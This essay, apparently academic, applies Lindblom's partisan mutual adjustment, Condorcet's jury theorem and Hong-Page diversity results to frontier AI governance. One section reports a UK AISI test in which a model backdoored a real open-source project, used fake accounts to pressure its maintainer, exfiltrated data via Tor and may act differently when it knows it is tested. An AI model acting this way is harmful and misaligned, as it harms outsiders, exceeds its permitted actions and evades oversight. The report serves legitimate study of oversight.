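Scharpf and Mohr name several conditions for their optimistic result. Control over decisions must be spread among the parties, some of them must be willing to form a leading coalition, and a rule must protect outsiders from harm they have not accepted. The parties must also care more about their own gains than about staying ahead of one another.

Control over frontier AI is spread out in the sense that partisan mutual adjustment requires, although a few companies and two states hold most of the relevant power.

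A leading coalition may be forming. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had publicly confirmed the plan on 15 September. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the model is FINRA, the body through which the American securities industry regulates brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the authority by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release and accredit auditors. The companies could follow the same testing standard while still racing to train the next model. The plan therefore falls short of the coalitions in the simulation, whose members chose their policies jointly and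 compensated any member who lost.

The protection of outsiders is the weakest point. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, describes an earlier White House plan for a joint public-private regulator. The plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. Outsiders could therefore obstruct a government-backed body, but they have no formal veto over a private one. Meta and many open-source developers will probably fall outside the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry fear that the new body will make it hard for some competitors, especially open-source developers, to help set the standards.

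Meta and Nvidia did join the three companies and xAI in signing a White House accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). But its commitments are voluntary, so a signatory can break them without anyone's consent. The public has even less protection. In the simulation, everyone affected by a decision is a player whose payoff counts towards general welfare. Most people whom an AI accident could harm, however, take no part in negotiations between developers, and no developer has to compensate them in advance for the risk.

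A failed proposal in the simulation leaves everyone's payoffs unchanged, whereas AI models keep improving while developers disagree about a slowdown. Scharpf and Mohr studied only situations where the parties could improve on their starting position. They suspected that vetoes would do worse than unrestrained action when the parties had to divide unavoidable losses, but did not test this. A company that sees a slowdown purely as lost revenue may think it is in that situation, even if the public would gain from the lower risk.

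Rivalry is a further obstacle. In Scharpf and Mohr's German example, one major party controlled the Bundestag while the other held a majority in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. The parties' desire to beat each other disrupted the usual bargaining between the federal government and the states. If two parties care only about their lead over each other, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, and no payment can make both better off. Developers' interests are not completely opposed, since they also want revenue and would suffer in a disaster. But ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition among the obstacles to a slowdown, along with the White House's reluctance to lose its edge over China.

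An agreement can still appeal to rivals if it slows them equally. Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while preserving each side's deterrent. The comparison works best when the rivals are roughly level. ABC News reports that Amodei considered a speed limit on self-improving AI harder to negotiate than joint testing or a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

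## Catching errors: what many partisans may see that one coordinator misses

The players in Scharpf and Mohr's simulation know exactly what every outcome is worth to them, but real decision-makers often overlook consequences altogether. Lindblom accepted these omissions because he expected other partisans to act as watchdogs for the neglected values.

### The highway programme

Lindblom explained the idea in 1961 with an invented highway programme. The President and some advisers decide to spend much more on highways to strengthen national defence, ease traffic and promote economic development. They don't consider whether each state gets a fair share of the money, how toll roads will stay profitable, how many people will die in car accidents, or whose homes the new roads will destroy. State representatives and toll-road authorities object by the time the programme reaches Congress. Other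 groups join in during the congressional debate, or later put pressure on the officials who carry out the programme. Churches respond only years later, when they see that too many people go driving on Sundays. They can then try to win people back without connecting the problem to the highways.

Policy as a whole can therefore take account of values that the highway planners ignored. The argument has four premises:

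1. Every decision-maker neglects some important consequences.
2. Somebody else notices each neglected consequence and cares about it.
3. That person or group can act on it somewhere, at some time.
4. When they act, the harm can still be repaired.

Lindblom defended the first premise at length, and the highway story makes the next two plausible. He did not state the fourth, but the argument depends on it. His own example shows that it can fail, because deaths in car accidents are irreversible, even though churches may win back their congregations.

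### Whose interests count, and for how much

Lindblom also hypothesized that partisan mutual adjustment lets any value that some group considers important influence policy. The group doesn't need a say in every decision, as long as it has influence somewhere.

Lindblom also thought that mutual adjustment often weighs conflicting interests satisfactorily. Society has no agreed formula for weighing them, so a central coordinator's weights would be partly arbitrary too. He expected policy to respond more to values that many people share or that some people hold intensely, partly because groups with related interests form alliances. Most citizens could stay out of politics without upsetting the balance, as long as the active minority had roughly the same mix of values as everyone else who cared about the outcome.

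A third hypothesis concerned consent. Democracy survives only if the main groups accept its rules, and some may demand concessions in return. Mutual adjustment makes it obvious when a group's frustration is becoming dangerous, so that others can decide whether to make concessions. Lindblom admitted that this can turn into blackmail, and thought it perhaps had in the fight against desegregation. The example is more damaging than he allowed, because it shows that a process can be good at keeping the peace and still leave a serious wrong uncorrected. White segregationists could threaten to withdraw their consent, and Black Americans suffered much of the harm from appeasing them.

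### Landau's case for duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau supported Lindblom's hope with an idea from engineering in a 1969 article on duplication and overlap in government. Engineers often make a machine more reliable by duplicating the parts that might fail. Landau argued that overlapping agencies can protect a government in the same way, so reformers who merge them to avoid waste may remove a safeguard.

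The arithmetic is simple. If each of n observers misses an error with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

qⁿ.

With q at 40%, three observers all miss the error 6.4% of the time, and five all miss it about 1% of the time. But observers who read the same reports and run the same tests tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared blind spot makes them all miss the error, and that otherwise they err independently as before. Five observers then all miss it about 11% of the time, and adding more observers cannot bring the figure below 10%. The same problem applies to theorems on group judgement.

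Duplication also produces false alarms. If each of five agencies has an independent 10% chance of objecting to a harmless project, and any one of them can stop it, they will stop 41% of harmless projects. Letting many people look for errors blocks far fewer harmless projects than giving each of them a veto.

### Noticing the wrong thing

Abram Bergson doubted the division of labour between partisans. He suspected that an official who neglects something important and trusts the wider process to weigh it properly might often be disappointed. He told Lindblom that even small choices require general views about whose gains matter, and he wanted officials to have some guiding principles, but he warned that even a common-sense principle could mislead them. For example, an official who measures a policy's costs by the prices of the goods it uses up will get them wrong if rationing has distorted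 those prices. Agencies that relied on the same prices would all make this error, however many there were.

Some of the people affected cannot speak up. Gerhard Colm, another commentator on Lindblom, asked how future generations could express their preferences about programmes that will affect them. Living people can speak for them, and Colm thought politics encouraged this to some extent, because a group that wants others' support usually has to appeal to the general interest. A defence contractor, for example, will not persuade many people to raise the defence budget by saying it would be good for business. But while a toll-road authority soon notices a fall in its revenue, a spokesman for future generations loses nothing personally by doing the job badly.

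Partisans who do speak up may argue about the wrong question. Henry Rowen, an assistant director of the US Bureau of the Budget, made this objection in *Bargaining and Analysis in Government* in 1966. He recalled that Americans had argued for years over whether the Soviet Union had more bombers, and later more missiles, than the United States, but had mostly neglected the more important question of how vulnerable the forces were. A country with more bombers than its rival may still be in greater danger if the rival can destroy them on the ground. Adding participants to the debate would have helped only if some of them had raised the question of vulnerability.

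Rowen also gave cases in which people saw an error and no one corrected it. Two of the American armed services spent many years preparing for quite different kinds of war, with incompatible weapons and supplies. Many people knew about the problem, but each service had a doctrine that justified what it was already doing.

### Power without information

The groups with the power to fix a problem are not always the ones that understand it. Rowen returned to highways as an example. Nobody doubted the power of the Bureau of Public Roads, but he questioned whether it knew enough to judge how its urban highways were shaping cities, or whether it considered this part of its job. The government was spending ten times as much on urban roads as on urban mass transit, and nobody was examining the balance between them. Some fixes also created new problems. Flood-control projects, for instance, encouraged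 people to build too much on land that could still flood.

Lindblom could answer that such policies are sometimes needed to win a group's consent. Rowen agreed that some were, but thought inertia and random differences in bargaining power explained at least as many. Neither of them had counted the cases. Rowen's deeper complaint was that if we call a policy good because a fair process produced it, we can never discover that a fair process has produced a bad one. Lindblom came close to judging policies this way when he wrote that we argue "the superiority of the outcome from the process". Rowen replied that some outcomes, such as nuclear war, are bad by almost anyone's standards.

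He did not want to replace bargaining with a rigid hierarchy, which he considered even worse. He wanted many groups to analyse policies systematically, and he wanted higher-level officials to make sure that agencies challenged one another, because such challenges work badly "if left to chance". This would keep Lindblom's many observers while making someone responsible for gaps in what they observe.

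In *An Adaptive Model of Bureaucratic Politics*, Bendor and Moe (1985) used a computer simulation to study how far short-sighted partisans can produce sensible policy. In their model, a consumer-protection agency deals with a 101-member legislature, and consumers and businesses reward or punish the legislators. The agency and the legislators learn by trial and error, repeating a move if it helped them last time and reversing it if it didn't. In most cases they settle on the level of enforcement at which consumers and businesses have equal political resources.

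That is a balance of power, which need not be the best policy. In one example, businesses are four times as effective as consumers at turning their stakes into political resources, but consumers start with more resources. If the agency wastes nothing, Bendor and Moe's formulas give the greatest net benefit at about 151 units of enforcement and the balance of power at about 178. The extra enforcement reduces the net benefit to society by only about 3% from its maximum. That is a good result for people who barely understand the effects of their own actions.

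Results were much worse when consumers ignored the taxes that paid for the agency. An agency that wanted a large budget and plenty of spare money cut its enforcement. Consumers demanded more protection, and legislators gave the agency more money. The agency learned that doing less work increased its budget and cut enforcement again, until its budget was growing without limit and it was doing almost nothing. Consumers had correctly noticed a problem, but the response to their complaints made it worse. This cycle stopped once consumers took account of their taxes, although the agency remained wasteful. Simple legislative oversight could also prevent it.

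### When trying again does not help

Lindblom trusted small steps partly because people can correct them later. Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, identified four conditions that make this approach less useful for coping with uncertainty. Small steps can mislead when there is a threshold. Suppose a fishery recovers fully each year unless boats take more than half of the fish, in which case it collapses. Officials who raise the quota from 30% to 35%, then to 40% and 45%, see no harm at any stage. Their experience makes increases to 50% and 55% look safe, but the increase to 55% destroys the fishery.

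In *A Model of Muddling Through* (1995), the political scientist Jonathan Bendor turned several of Lindblom's claims into a mathematical model. He proved that repeated attempts at a problem, and having several decision-makers work on it at once, help if policies in different areas don't conflict, or conflict only in certain ways. With other realistic kinds of conflict, neither helps. The case for small steps is weaker still, because Bendor found many plausible situations in which they have no advantage.

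As in the testing game, each side's improvement may hurt the other side more than it helps its own, and repeated corrections then add to the loss. Suppose that each time a transport department revises its plans, it gains 2 points and a housing department loses 3, and that each time the housing department revises its plans, it gains 2 and the transport department loses 3. If both revise once per round, each is 5 points worse off after five rounds, and more frequent corrections would speed up the decline.

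Bendor's results therefore refute any general claim that more attempts and more decision-makers produce better policy. They do not prove that a central coordinator would do better and, being theorems, cannot establish how often harmful conflicts occur in real governments. Callander (2008) reached a similarly mixed conclusion with a model of voters who learn what policies do by trying them. The voters often find good policies, but they can also get stuck with poor ones. Bendor later became more favourable to Lindblom. In 1995 he had described incrementalism, the theory that policy does and should proceed by small steps, as dormant. In *Incrementalism* (Bendor, 2015), he wrote that its components were flourishing in applied fields such as computer science, where researchers use local search, repeated adaptation and the combined intelligence of many minds. However, governments often cannot undo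 a failed attempt and start again, as a programmer usually can.

### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict data centre construction (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026, citing CNBC). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). According to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), voters worried about electricity bills, land use and local control. These concerns differ from those of the national officials and companies that argue over chips, safety and the race with China.

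This is much like Lindblom's highway story. National AI policy had neglected some local burdens, and the people who bore them found somewhere else to act. They did not need to join the negotiations between developers and the White House, or to have any opinion about frontier models. The issue also reached state politics. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the winning candidate for governor of Texas had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. The winning Senate candidate had called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which was projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. A local organiser told Ruddock that rural voters had connected this money with the closure of their schools.

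The votes are good evidence that neglected interests can find a way to act. But opponents are more likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they are already strong, so the near-unanimous result in these 41 places may not represent the country. The response was also slow in some places. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the results with a fight that Black environmental organisers had been waging for years.

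It is also unclear how much harm the votes will prevent. A company that cannot build in one town may build in another, where residents are poorer or less organised. If both towns buy power from the same grid, residents of the first may still pay higher electricity bills. The votes also did not address the dangers of the models that developers train in these buildings. People in another state or country had no vote, though they may have a larger stake in those dangers than the town's residents have in their zoning rules.

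### The UK test of Mythos 5

The second case comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI (2026) reports that during its cybersecurity tests in July, models acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst incident, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

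AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its security staff saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises what followed. AISI reviewed 122 runs of the same test with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI published a first report on 4 August. Anthropic did its own investigation and in October called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

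This supports Lindblom in two respects. First, a public body with no product to sell found and published serious misconduct by a company's model, and the company then examined it too. Second, the software maintainer did what the churches do in the highway story. Mythos 5 needed the maintainer's approval, and the maintainer did not accept the code. A volunteer or employee who checks contributions to protect a project can stop an AI attack without knowing about AISI's tests.

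But the error was partly AISI's own. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, and it acknowledged that these choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour. AISI discovered the behaviour because data left by a conspicuous route, and it might have taken much longer to notice an attack that left no such trace.

AISI then replayed the test in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models. Anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning may therefore mistake an attack for a harmless exercise.

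Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training has improved the models or they have become more aware of being tested. Having two organisations with different interests study the same evidence is useful, especially since a developer would naturally prefer to believe that its training worked. If the models have instead become more aware of being tested, they may still misbehave when they believe nobody is testing them. More evaluators running similar tests would then miss the same misbehaviour, and Landau's arithmetic would overstate how much safety they add.

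### Errors that cannot wait

Later correction works only if people act before the harm is beyond repair. If it takes time d for someone who cares to notice a harm, and a further time a for them to do something about it, they succeed only if

d + a < T,

where T is the time until the harm becomes irreparable. In the highway story, the churches can take ten years to notice the problem because T is very long. Hidden errors increase d, and fast ones reduce T. If an error is irreversible from the start, T is zero and later correction is impossible. More observers may reduce d, but they can increase a if they all have to agree on a response.

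The UK test shows how short these times can be. An agent that works continuously for 34 hours can do a lot of damage before a committee meets, and a ballot measure takes months. AI errors can also be permanent. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies. Quick incident reports help with fast errors, but they come too late to prevent the copying of published weights.

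Often repair becomes harder the longer people wait, and T is not a fixed deadline. Pierson (2000) explains that in some social processes, switching to an alternative becomes much harder over time. In Li's (2015) model of legislation, lawmakers add rules that build on earlier ones, so they must remove the newest rules before they can reach the older ones. If the third of ten rules turns out to be a mistake, they have to repeal seven others first. A regulator might face a similar problem with a flawed AI model after thousands of companies had built products on it.

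An error may also weaken the people who could correct it. Bendor and Moe acknowledge in a footnote that their simulation assumes losing a political fight does not severely weaken the losers. Without this assumption, winners could use each victory to win the next, and the system might never return to balance. An AI developer that became too powerful to regulate, or a model that learned to deceive its monitors, would violate the same assumption.

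Lindblom's defenders can reply that a central coordinator also faces irreversible errors, with fewer people looking for them. That is a good reason to want many observers, but they must be able to examine a decision before it takes effect. Voters do this when they reject a data centre before construction, as do researchers when they provoke a model's misconduct in a simulation, where it harms no one. Their objections protect people only if someone can delay the decision. Giving every observer that power would also stop many harmless projects, so someone has to decide which errors are dangerous enough to justify a veto.

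## Aggregating knowledge: what the theorems show and assume

Whoever decides which errors justify a veto needs a great deal of knowledge, most of which other people hold. Lindblom thought that partisans, by acting on what each of them knows, bring facts into policy that no coordinator could collect, and that the resulting policy is often better. The votes against data centres support only the first claim. Residents acted on what they knew about their electricity bills and their land, but that doesn't settle whether the country should build fewer data centres.

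Testing the claim about better policy requires some way to judge a decision other than by how people reached it. In *Roundtable on Epistemic Democracy and its Critics* (Knight, Landemore and colleagues, 2016), the political theorist Hélène Landemore called this a "procedure-independent standard of correctness". For factual matters, she suggested checking whether the policy works. Jack Knight warned that "better" is a more slippery standard than "true", because people who use it must explain what the policy is better than, and in what respect. Lindblom tended to infer the quality of an outcome from the process, but three mathematical results about groups start from an independent standard, so they offer a stricter test of his hopes.

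### Hayek's argument and the missing prices

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) made the best-known argument about using scattered knowledge. He observed that the facts an economy depends on never exist in one place. Many concern passing local circumstances, such as an idle machine, a surplus that could cover an interruption in supplies, or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey these facts to a central planner, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot must make the decisions.

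Those people also need to fit their decisions to the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that prices let them do this. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers everywhere then use less tin or switch to substitutes, which raises the price of the substitutes, and hardly anyone needs to know why tin has become scarce.

Politics has no equivalent of the price system. When the price of tin rises, a manufacturer learns how much scarcer tin has become and has to pay more for whatever it still uses. A developer that reads a new law learns what it must do, but not how much harm the legislators expected to prevent. A lobby that calls the law ruinous loses nothing by exaggerating. Some political acts do require a sacrifice and so reveal something about priorities, as when a company gives up one demand to win another or an official resigns in protest. But a lawsuit that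 would bankrupt a small charity is a minor expense for a large developer, so the willingness to sue is a poor measure of how much is at stake. Prices also depend on what people can pay, but they at least let thousands of strangers compare their options on a single scale.

Hayek's argument therefore supports leaving many decisions to people with local knowledge, but gives little reason to expect those decisions to fit together when no prices connect them. He also conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge available, although somebody has to choose the experts. Knowledge of what a model can do in a laboratory test is close to scientific knowledge, while knowledge of how nurses on a night shift actually use it is local. Hayek's reasoning is compatible with having an expert body test models while hospitals decide for themselves whether to use them.

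He was less favourable towards a compromise between central planning and competition, in which organised industries do the planning. He called this monopoly and thought few people like it when they see it. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is somewhat similar, although its rules would cover safety, not output or prices.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet published the oldest of the three results in 1785. An odd number n of voters choose by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct option with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then correct with probability

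P = the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above one half but below 1, P rises as the group grows and approaches certainty. With three voters and p = 0.6, for instance, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, which makes 0.648 in total.

The theorem is very sensitive to its assumptions. In the table, the 60% and 40% competence columns assume independent voters. The shared error column assumes that one question in five is misleading, perhaps because everybody has read the same faulty report. Each voter has a 20% chance of being right on a misleading question and a 70% chance on the others, so the average is still 60%.

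| Voters | 60% competence | 60% on average, with shared error | 40% competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | 2% |

With shared error, 101 voters get almost every ordinary question right and almost every misleading question wrong, so adding voters cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%. Real voters are more like these voters than like Condorcet's independent ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds make mistakes but still do better than small groups. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group does worse, and a hundred misinformed people are almost certain to choose wrongly.

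Shared evidence can sometimes help a group. Dietrich and Spiekermann also find a basic tension between independence and competence, because what makes voters better informed often makes them think alike. Suppose the members of a committee can either judge for themselves, each being right 60% of the time, or all follow a single expert report that is right 85% of the time. Eleven members do better with the report, since a majority vote on their own judgements would be right only 75% of the time. A hundred and one members would do better without it, provided their judgements were independent.

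The theorem applies poorly to Lindblom's partisans. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that it assumes one alternative is objectively correct, but a legislator who wants lower taxes for their own sake is not trying to identify a correct answer. Bargaining adds another difficulty, because a senator who supports an AI bill in exchange for a new bridge casts a vote that contains no information about the bill.

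The theorem is more useful for narrow factual questions, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, on which partisans might share an interest in the truth or at least can't choose the answer. Even on these questions, interests can lower competence. If every developer profits from concluding that its models are safe to release, they will tend to err in the same direction, and agreement among five developers may be little better evidence than the conclusion of one.

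### Averages, exaggeration and power

Many questions call for a number. The diversity prediction theorem, which Hong and Page made well known, applies to groups that average their estimates. Let θ be the true value, sᵢ the estimate of person i, and c the average of all the estimates. Each person's error splits into two parts:

sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the group produces a cross term, 2(c − θ) times the average of (sᵢ − c). That average is zero, because deviations from a mean always cancel out. What remains, after rearranging, is

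(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)².

In words, the collective error equals the average individual error minus the diversity of the estimates.

Suppose three agencies predict that a safety review will take 10, 20 and 36 weeks, and the review takes 20. Their average prediction is 22, so the collective squared error is 2², or 4. The individual squared errors are 100, 0 and 256, which average 118.7. The predictions differ from 22 by 12, 2 and 14, and the average of the squares of these differences, called the diversity, is 114.7. The collective error equals the average individual error minus the diversity, or 118.7 − 114.7 = 4. The average prediction is far more accurate than the agencies are on average, although the agency that predicted 20 weeks was exactly right.

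More diversity does not necessarily make a group more accurate. If the last agency had said 66 instead of 36, diversity would have risen to 594.7, but the average individual error would have risen even more, increasing the collective error from 4 to 144. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, criticises Landemore for writing that an extra unit of diversity reduces collective error as much as an extra unit of ability. This would be true only if the other quantity stayed fixed, and the two usually change together because they depend on the same estimates. Page has acknowledged the point elsewhere, writing that it makes no sense to pick a team for its diversity alone.

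The formula is an identity, so it holds for any numbers, including dishonest ones, and partisans often have a reason to be dishonest. If the agency that believes in 36 weeks knows what the others have said, it can report 78. The average is then exactly 36, and the group's error equals that agency's own error of 256. Using the median, the middle estimate, would prevent this, since the median of 10, 20 and 78 is still 20. Groups can therefore limit the damage by choosing a better rule, but they must first agree to be bound by one.

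When partisans bargain over a number, the result is more like a weighted average than a simple one, with power setting the weights. If the agency that said 36 weeks has 80% of the weight and the others have 10% each, they settle on 31.8 weeks, with an error of about 139. The theorem still holds if every average in it uses the same weights, but it doesn't imply that the powerful are well informed. In Rowen's example, the Bureau of Public Roads was undoubtedly powerful, but it was doubtful how well it understood its effects on cities.

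### Hong and Page's problem-solvers

The most ambitious result is about groups that search for a solution together. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page reported that a team picked at random from a varied pool of capable problem-solvers did better than a team of the best individuals. They summarized this as "diversity trumps ability".

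Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, rebuilt the simulation behind the claim. The problem is a loop of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100 that represents the quality of an answer. Each problem-solver has three different step lengths between 1 and 12. It tries them in turn, moves whenever the new point is higher, and stops when no step leads to a higher point. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. Over 1,000 random landscapes, teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, against 92.53 for teams of the nine best individuals, and the random team scored higher 97.6% of the time. The best individuals tend to use the same step lengths. On one landscape, all nine had both 4 and 12 among their three, so they often got stuck in the same places.

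Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the result. A simplified version of an example by Romaniega shows how it works. Options a, b, c and d are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100. Ana can move only from a to b and from c to d, and Ben can move only from b to c. Averaged over the four starting points, Ana reaches 75 and Ben about 69, so Ana is the better problem-solver. If they start at a and work together, Ana moves to b, Ben to c, and Ana to d, whereas two copies of Ana would stop at b.

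The theorem depends on several conditions that the example meets:

- Everyone ranks the options in the same way, and no two options are equally good.
- Nobody ever makes the current solution worse.
- No individual always finds the best option, but wherever the group gets stuck short of it, somebody can improve the solution.
- There is a single best individual, and any number of copies of that individual do no better than one.

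Under these conditions, a group that includes everybody always finds the best option, while the best individual sometimes doesn't. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), complained that this does little more than restate the assumptions. The theorem also compares groups of clones. In one possible application, there are six different problem-solvers, and fifty drawn at random from the six, with repeats, will beat the best fifty out of 10,000 drawn the same way. This is because the random fifty will almost certainly include all six kinds, while the best fifty will all be copies of one. An employer choosing among real applicants can learn nothing from this comparison, although Page, in *Making the Difference*, used the same logic to explain why companies with varied staff often perform best.

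Thompson also objected to the simulation. She built teams with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than a typical random team. She concluded that the random teams succeeded because of their randomness. Computer scientists have long known that randomness can improve an algorithm.

Her critics have answered some of this. The original theorem failed when options were tied, but Grim and colleagues report that Page and another defender, Daniel Kuehn, found this easy to repair. Grim and colleagues also reject her explanation of the simulation. Hong and Page's measure treats the step lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different because no number is in the same position, even though both contain the same steps. When Grim and colleagues built teams that covered as many step lengths as possible, those teams clearly beat random ones, so diversity does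 help in the simulation if it means having more step lengths.

But the best individuals in the original simulation are not experts in the ordinary sense, because the landscapes are random and a solver that excels on one is no more likely than any other to excel on the next. Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother by giving neighbouring points similar heights. Success then carried over from one landscape to another, as expertise should, and the best individuals made the better team once smoothness passed a fairly low level. Their lead was small and disappeared when solvers could draw on a much wider range of steps. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* sensibly concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that models of this kind are not reliable evidence of when it does.

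Landemore built a case for democracy on Hong and Page's result. She argued that nobody can foresee which problems a country will face, so nobody can choose the right experts in advance, and including everyone is the easiest way to get a variety of approaches. Romaniega replies that including more people adds variety but also risks including some who make solutions worse. He proves a rival theorem in which a less varied but more able group outperforms a more varied one. The theorem assumes that one member of the varied group makes the solution worse at one point, and that the discussion ends if members start undoing each other's changes. His conclusion follows from his assumptions about as directly as Hong and Page's does from theirs, and he doesn't claim that his theorem describes society. Neither theorem can prove much about democracy without evidence on which assumptions are true.

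Of the three results, this one looks most like mutual adjustment, because each participant starts from what the others have done and needs no overview. But everyone must rank the options alike, which makes it closer to Polanyi's scientists than to Lindblom's partisans. If Ben thinks c is worse than b, he will not move, and the pair stop at b. If he prefers a to b, he will undo Ana's move, and they may go back and forth indefinitely. Scharpf and Mohr's simulation, in which every player has separate payoffs, is a better guide to what partisans can expect.

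### Agendas and the order of moves

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences, raises a different doubt. When people want different things, there may be no outcome for a good process to find. Suppose three legislators, P, Q and R, must choose whether to license developers, audit them or only require them to disclose their safety practices. R ranks audits last, believing that they give false assurance.

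| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Licences | Audits | Disclosure |
| Q | Audits | Disclosure | Licences |
| R | Disclosure | Licences | Audits |

If they vote first between licences and audits, licences win by two votes to one and then lose to disclosure. If they start with audits and disclosure, audits win and then lose to licences. If they start with disclosure and licences, disclosure wins and then loses to audits. Whoever chooses the order of the votes can therefore get any of the three.

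The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a consistent social ranking can satisfy all four of a set of mild-looking conditions. The method must work for any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank two options only by how people rank those two, and not copy one person's ranking regardless of what others prefer. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that when policies differ in more than one respect and people vote for the option they prefer at each stage, a series of majority votes can usually lead from any policy to any other.

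The outcome can depend on order in the same way when partisans don't vote. In the game about formats for AI agents, whichever developer finished first got its own format.

Lindblom denied that society has an agreed formula for weighing interests. He could answer that mutual adjustment only has to produce a decision, not a consistent ranking of everything society prefers. This is a good reply to Arrow but a weaker one to McKelvey, whose result is about decisions. Neither theorem supports having a central coordinator. A coordinator could end the legislators' cycle by following her own ranking, but the outcome would then reflect her values rather than theirs.

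The reply somewhat weakens Lindblom's case, because if the same people with the same aims could have reached licences, audits or disclosure depending on who moved first, then reaching audits is no sign that the process weighed their interests well. Knight argues that discussion can partly remedy this by improving what people know about one another's preferences. If discussion persuaded R that audits are at least better than licences, audits would beat both alternatives whatever the order. But discussion could just as easily reveal a new dimension of disagreement.

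### How independent are judgements about AI?

For factual questions about AI, the crucial condition in the theorems is that judgements are independent, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. Governments, journalists and rival companies often rely on the same few evaluators and the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for models. If the questions have leaked into the training data, everyone who relies on the scores will overrate the models. Nine companies include capability thresholds in their safety policies, but if some of them copied the idea, they haven't made nine separate judgements that it works. Even AISI and Anthropic, which disagree about why newer models behave better, are interpreting much of the same evidence.

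A simple formula shows what is at stake. Suppose n evaluators estimate a risk without bias and with equal accuracy, and the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is r. The expected squared error of their average, as a share of a single evaluator's, is

r + (1 − r)/n.

If evaluators' errors are independent, averaging ten estimates cuts the expected squared error to 10% of a single evaluator's. If the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is 0.5, averaging ten estimates cuts it only to 55%, and averaging a thousand only to about 50%.

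Nobody can look up r for AI governance, but researchers have measured something similar in language models, which matters wherever agencies or companies use one model to check another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random errors. Across 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random errors. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

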